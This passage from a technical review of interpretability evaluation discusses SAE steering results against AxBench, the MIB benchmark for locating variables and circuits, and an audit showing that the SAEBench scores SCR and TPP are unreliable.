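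This only partly reverses the AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs are easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also selected latents that matched a tag well, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole published list. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but it doesn't help someone who needs a concept that no latent matches.

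They present tuning the strength for each latent as another difference from AxBench, but AxBench also reports tuning it for each concept. Their tuning differs in using 20 instructions and repeated cross-validation, which makes the choice of strength more reliable. They also found answers that clearly contained the concept but received a concept rating of 0. A small trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods. Running LoRA and the difference of means on the Stack Exchange concepts would settle most of these questions.

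### Finding a variable inside a model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods rather than for a practical task. In one part, the method has to find where a model stores a variable from a hypothesised algorithm. For example, the usual way of adding 17 and 25 carries a one from the units to the tens. If we replace that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. The benchmark makes the corresponding replacement in the language model, copying only the features the method identified, and counts how often the model's answer changes in the same way.

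The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The variables are the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question, the continent of a city, and the carried digit.

| Features copied | Answer position | Continent | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) |
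| Single entries of the state | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) |
| The whole state | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) |

SAE latents did no better than neurons, the single entries of the hidden state that they are meant to improve on. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the same supervised procedure selected the neurons, components and latents. DAS had an advantage because it builds its directions by maximising the score that the benchmark reports. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that find features without labels.

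Every method scored at chance on the carried digit in Gemma. The model may store the digit in a nonlinear form, or it may add without carrying. A low score on this kind of benchmark can therefore result from a wrong hypothesis about the model's algorithm rather than a flaw in the method.

Another part of MIB addresses a word that researchers had used for two different measures. A circuit is "faithful" if it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, which is usually measured as

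*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the model's preference for the right answer and "nothing" means that every component is disabled. Suppose a circuit leaves out components that push towards wrong answers and reaches *f* = 1.2. Someone looking for the components that help performance would count this as a success, while someone who wants to explain the whole model would count it as an error of 0.2. MIB reports the two as separate scores, each calculated over a range of circuit sizes so that a method can't gain from a lucky choice of size. It also keeps a private test set, which for some tasks includes names and objects that are absent from the public data.

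MIB is much better controlled than the informal comparisons it replaces. But a high score shows only that a method can locate variables or circuits, and whether this helps with anything else needs a separate test.

### An audit of SAE scores

Researchers who design SAEs mostly compare them on SAEBench, a collection of proxy scores. Chanin examined six of these in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Four of them matter most here:

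- Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier restricted to a few latents predicts a concept. It uses five datasets.
- The sae-probes version does the same with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the probe's weight penalty by cross-validation.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It disables the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
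- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) disables the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks that this probe suffers more than the probes for other classes.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any difference between runs was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of those five scores, the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must differ by about 3.93*s* (2.78 · √2 · *s*) for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

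| Score | Latents used or disabled | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

He then trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents disabled, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the standard 10 latents disabled, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

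Closely related SAEs were harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including sparse probing with one latent, each seed produced a different winner. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best one may have won because of its seed.

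The decline of SCR and TPP during training is suspicious but not conclusive, because training may not improve an SAE's features even when it improves reconstruction. To settle this, Chanin used 35 SAEs of known quality, trained on SynthSAEBench and covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of the tasks. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which measures how closely the learned directions match the planted ones. A score that ranked the SAEs in the same order as the MCC would have a correlation of 1.

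| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents disabled, better SAEs tended to have worse SCR scores. At the standard setting of 10, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made of the planted directions themselves, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though that setting looks acceptable in the table. Oddly, at every setting in the table, TPP tracked the MCC more closely when the tasks concerned features that the SAEs had no room to learn.

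Sparse probing did reasonably well but saturated. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is also a poor measure of whether latents are active at the right times, because a probe can set its own threshold for a latent that is active too often, and the SAE isn't penalised. In the same setting, the correlation between probing accuracy and F1, which does penalise such errors, was −0.22. Chanin accepts a score that tracks either the MCC or F1, which is a lenient standard.

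### Failing a synthetic test and passing one

Eleven trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect dictionary, so a higher SCR score does not always mean a better dictionary. This test is a sound use of synthetic data because a single counterexample can refute a general claim.

The synthetic results alone don't rule out that SCR works in language models. The synthetic tasks only imitate the original ones, and each run used just 9 to 12 pairs of features. In other versions of the synthetic model, the correlation between standard SCR and the MCC ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10, so SCR may work well under some conditions. But nobody knows which version a given language model resembles, and on Gemma, a real model, SCR fell during training. The synthetic and Gemma results support each other, because the main objection to each doesn't apply to the other. Together they are good grounds for Chanin's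 advice to stop using SCR and TPP.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the synthetic data. Sparse probing tracked the planted directions in vectors where every concept was a direction or a simple combination of directions. In a language model, some concepts may have a different form. Real text also has accidental cues that the synthetic tasks lack, such as the full stops in the ChatGPT dataset. Chanin says he can't be certain that a score that passes his checks is correct for language models. The synthetic test could not be run on two of the six scores. One uses a language model to describe latents in words, which requires real text, and the other requires a model whose answers the experimenter can change.

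Even a perfect measure of dictionary quality would not show whether better dictionaries help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing the probing performance of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when many papers set out to improve reconstruction. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.
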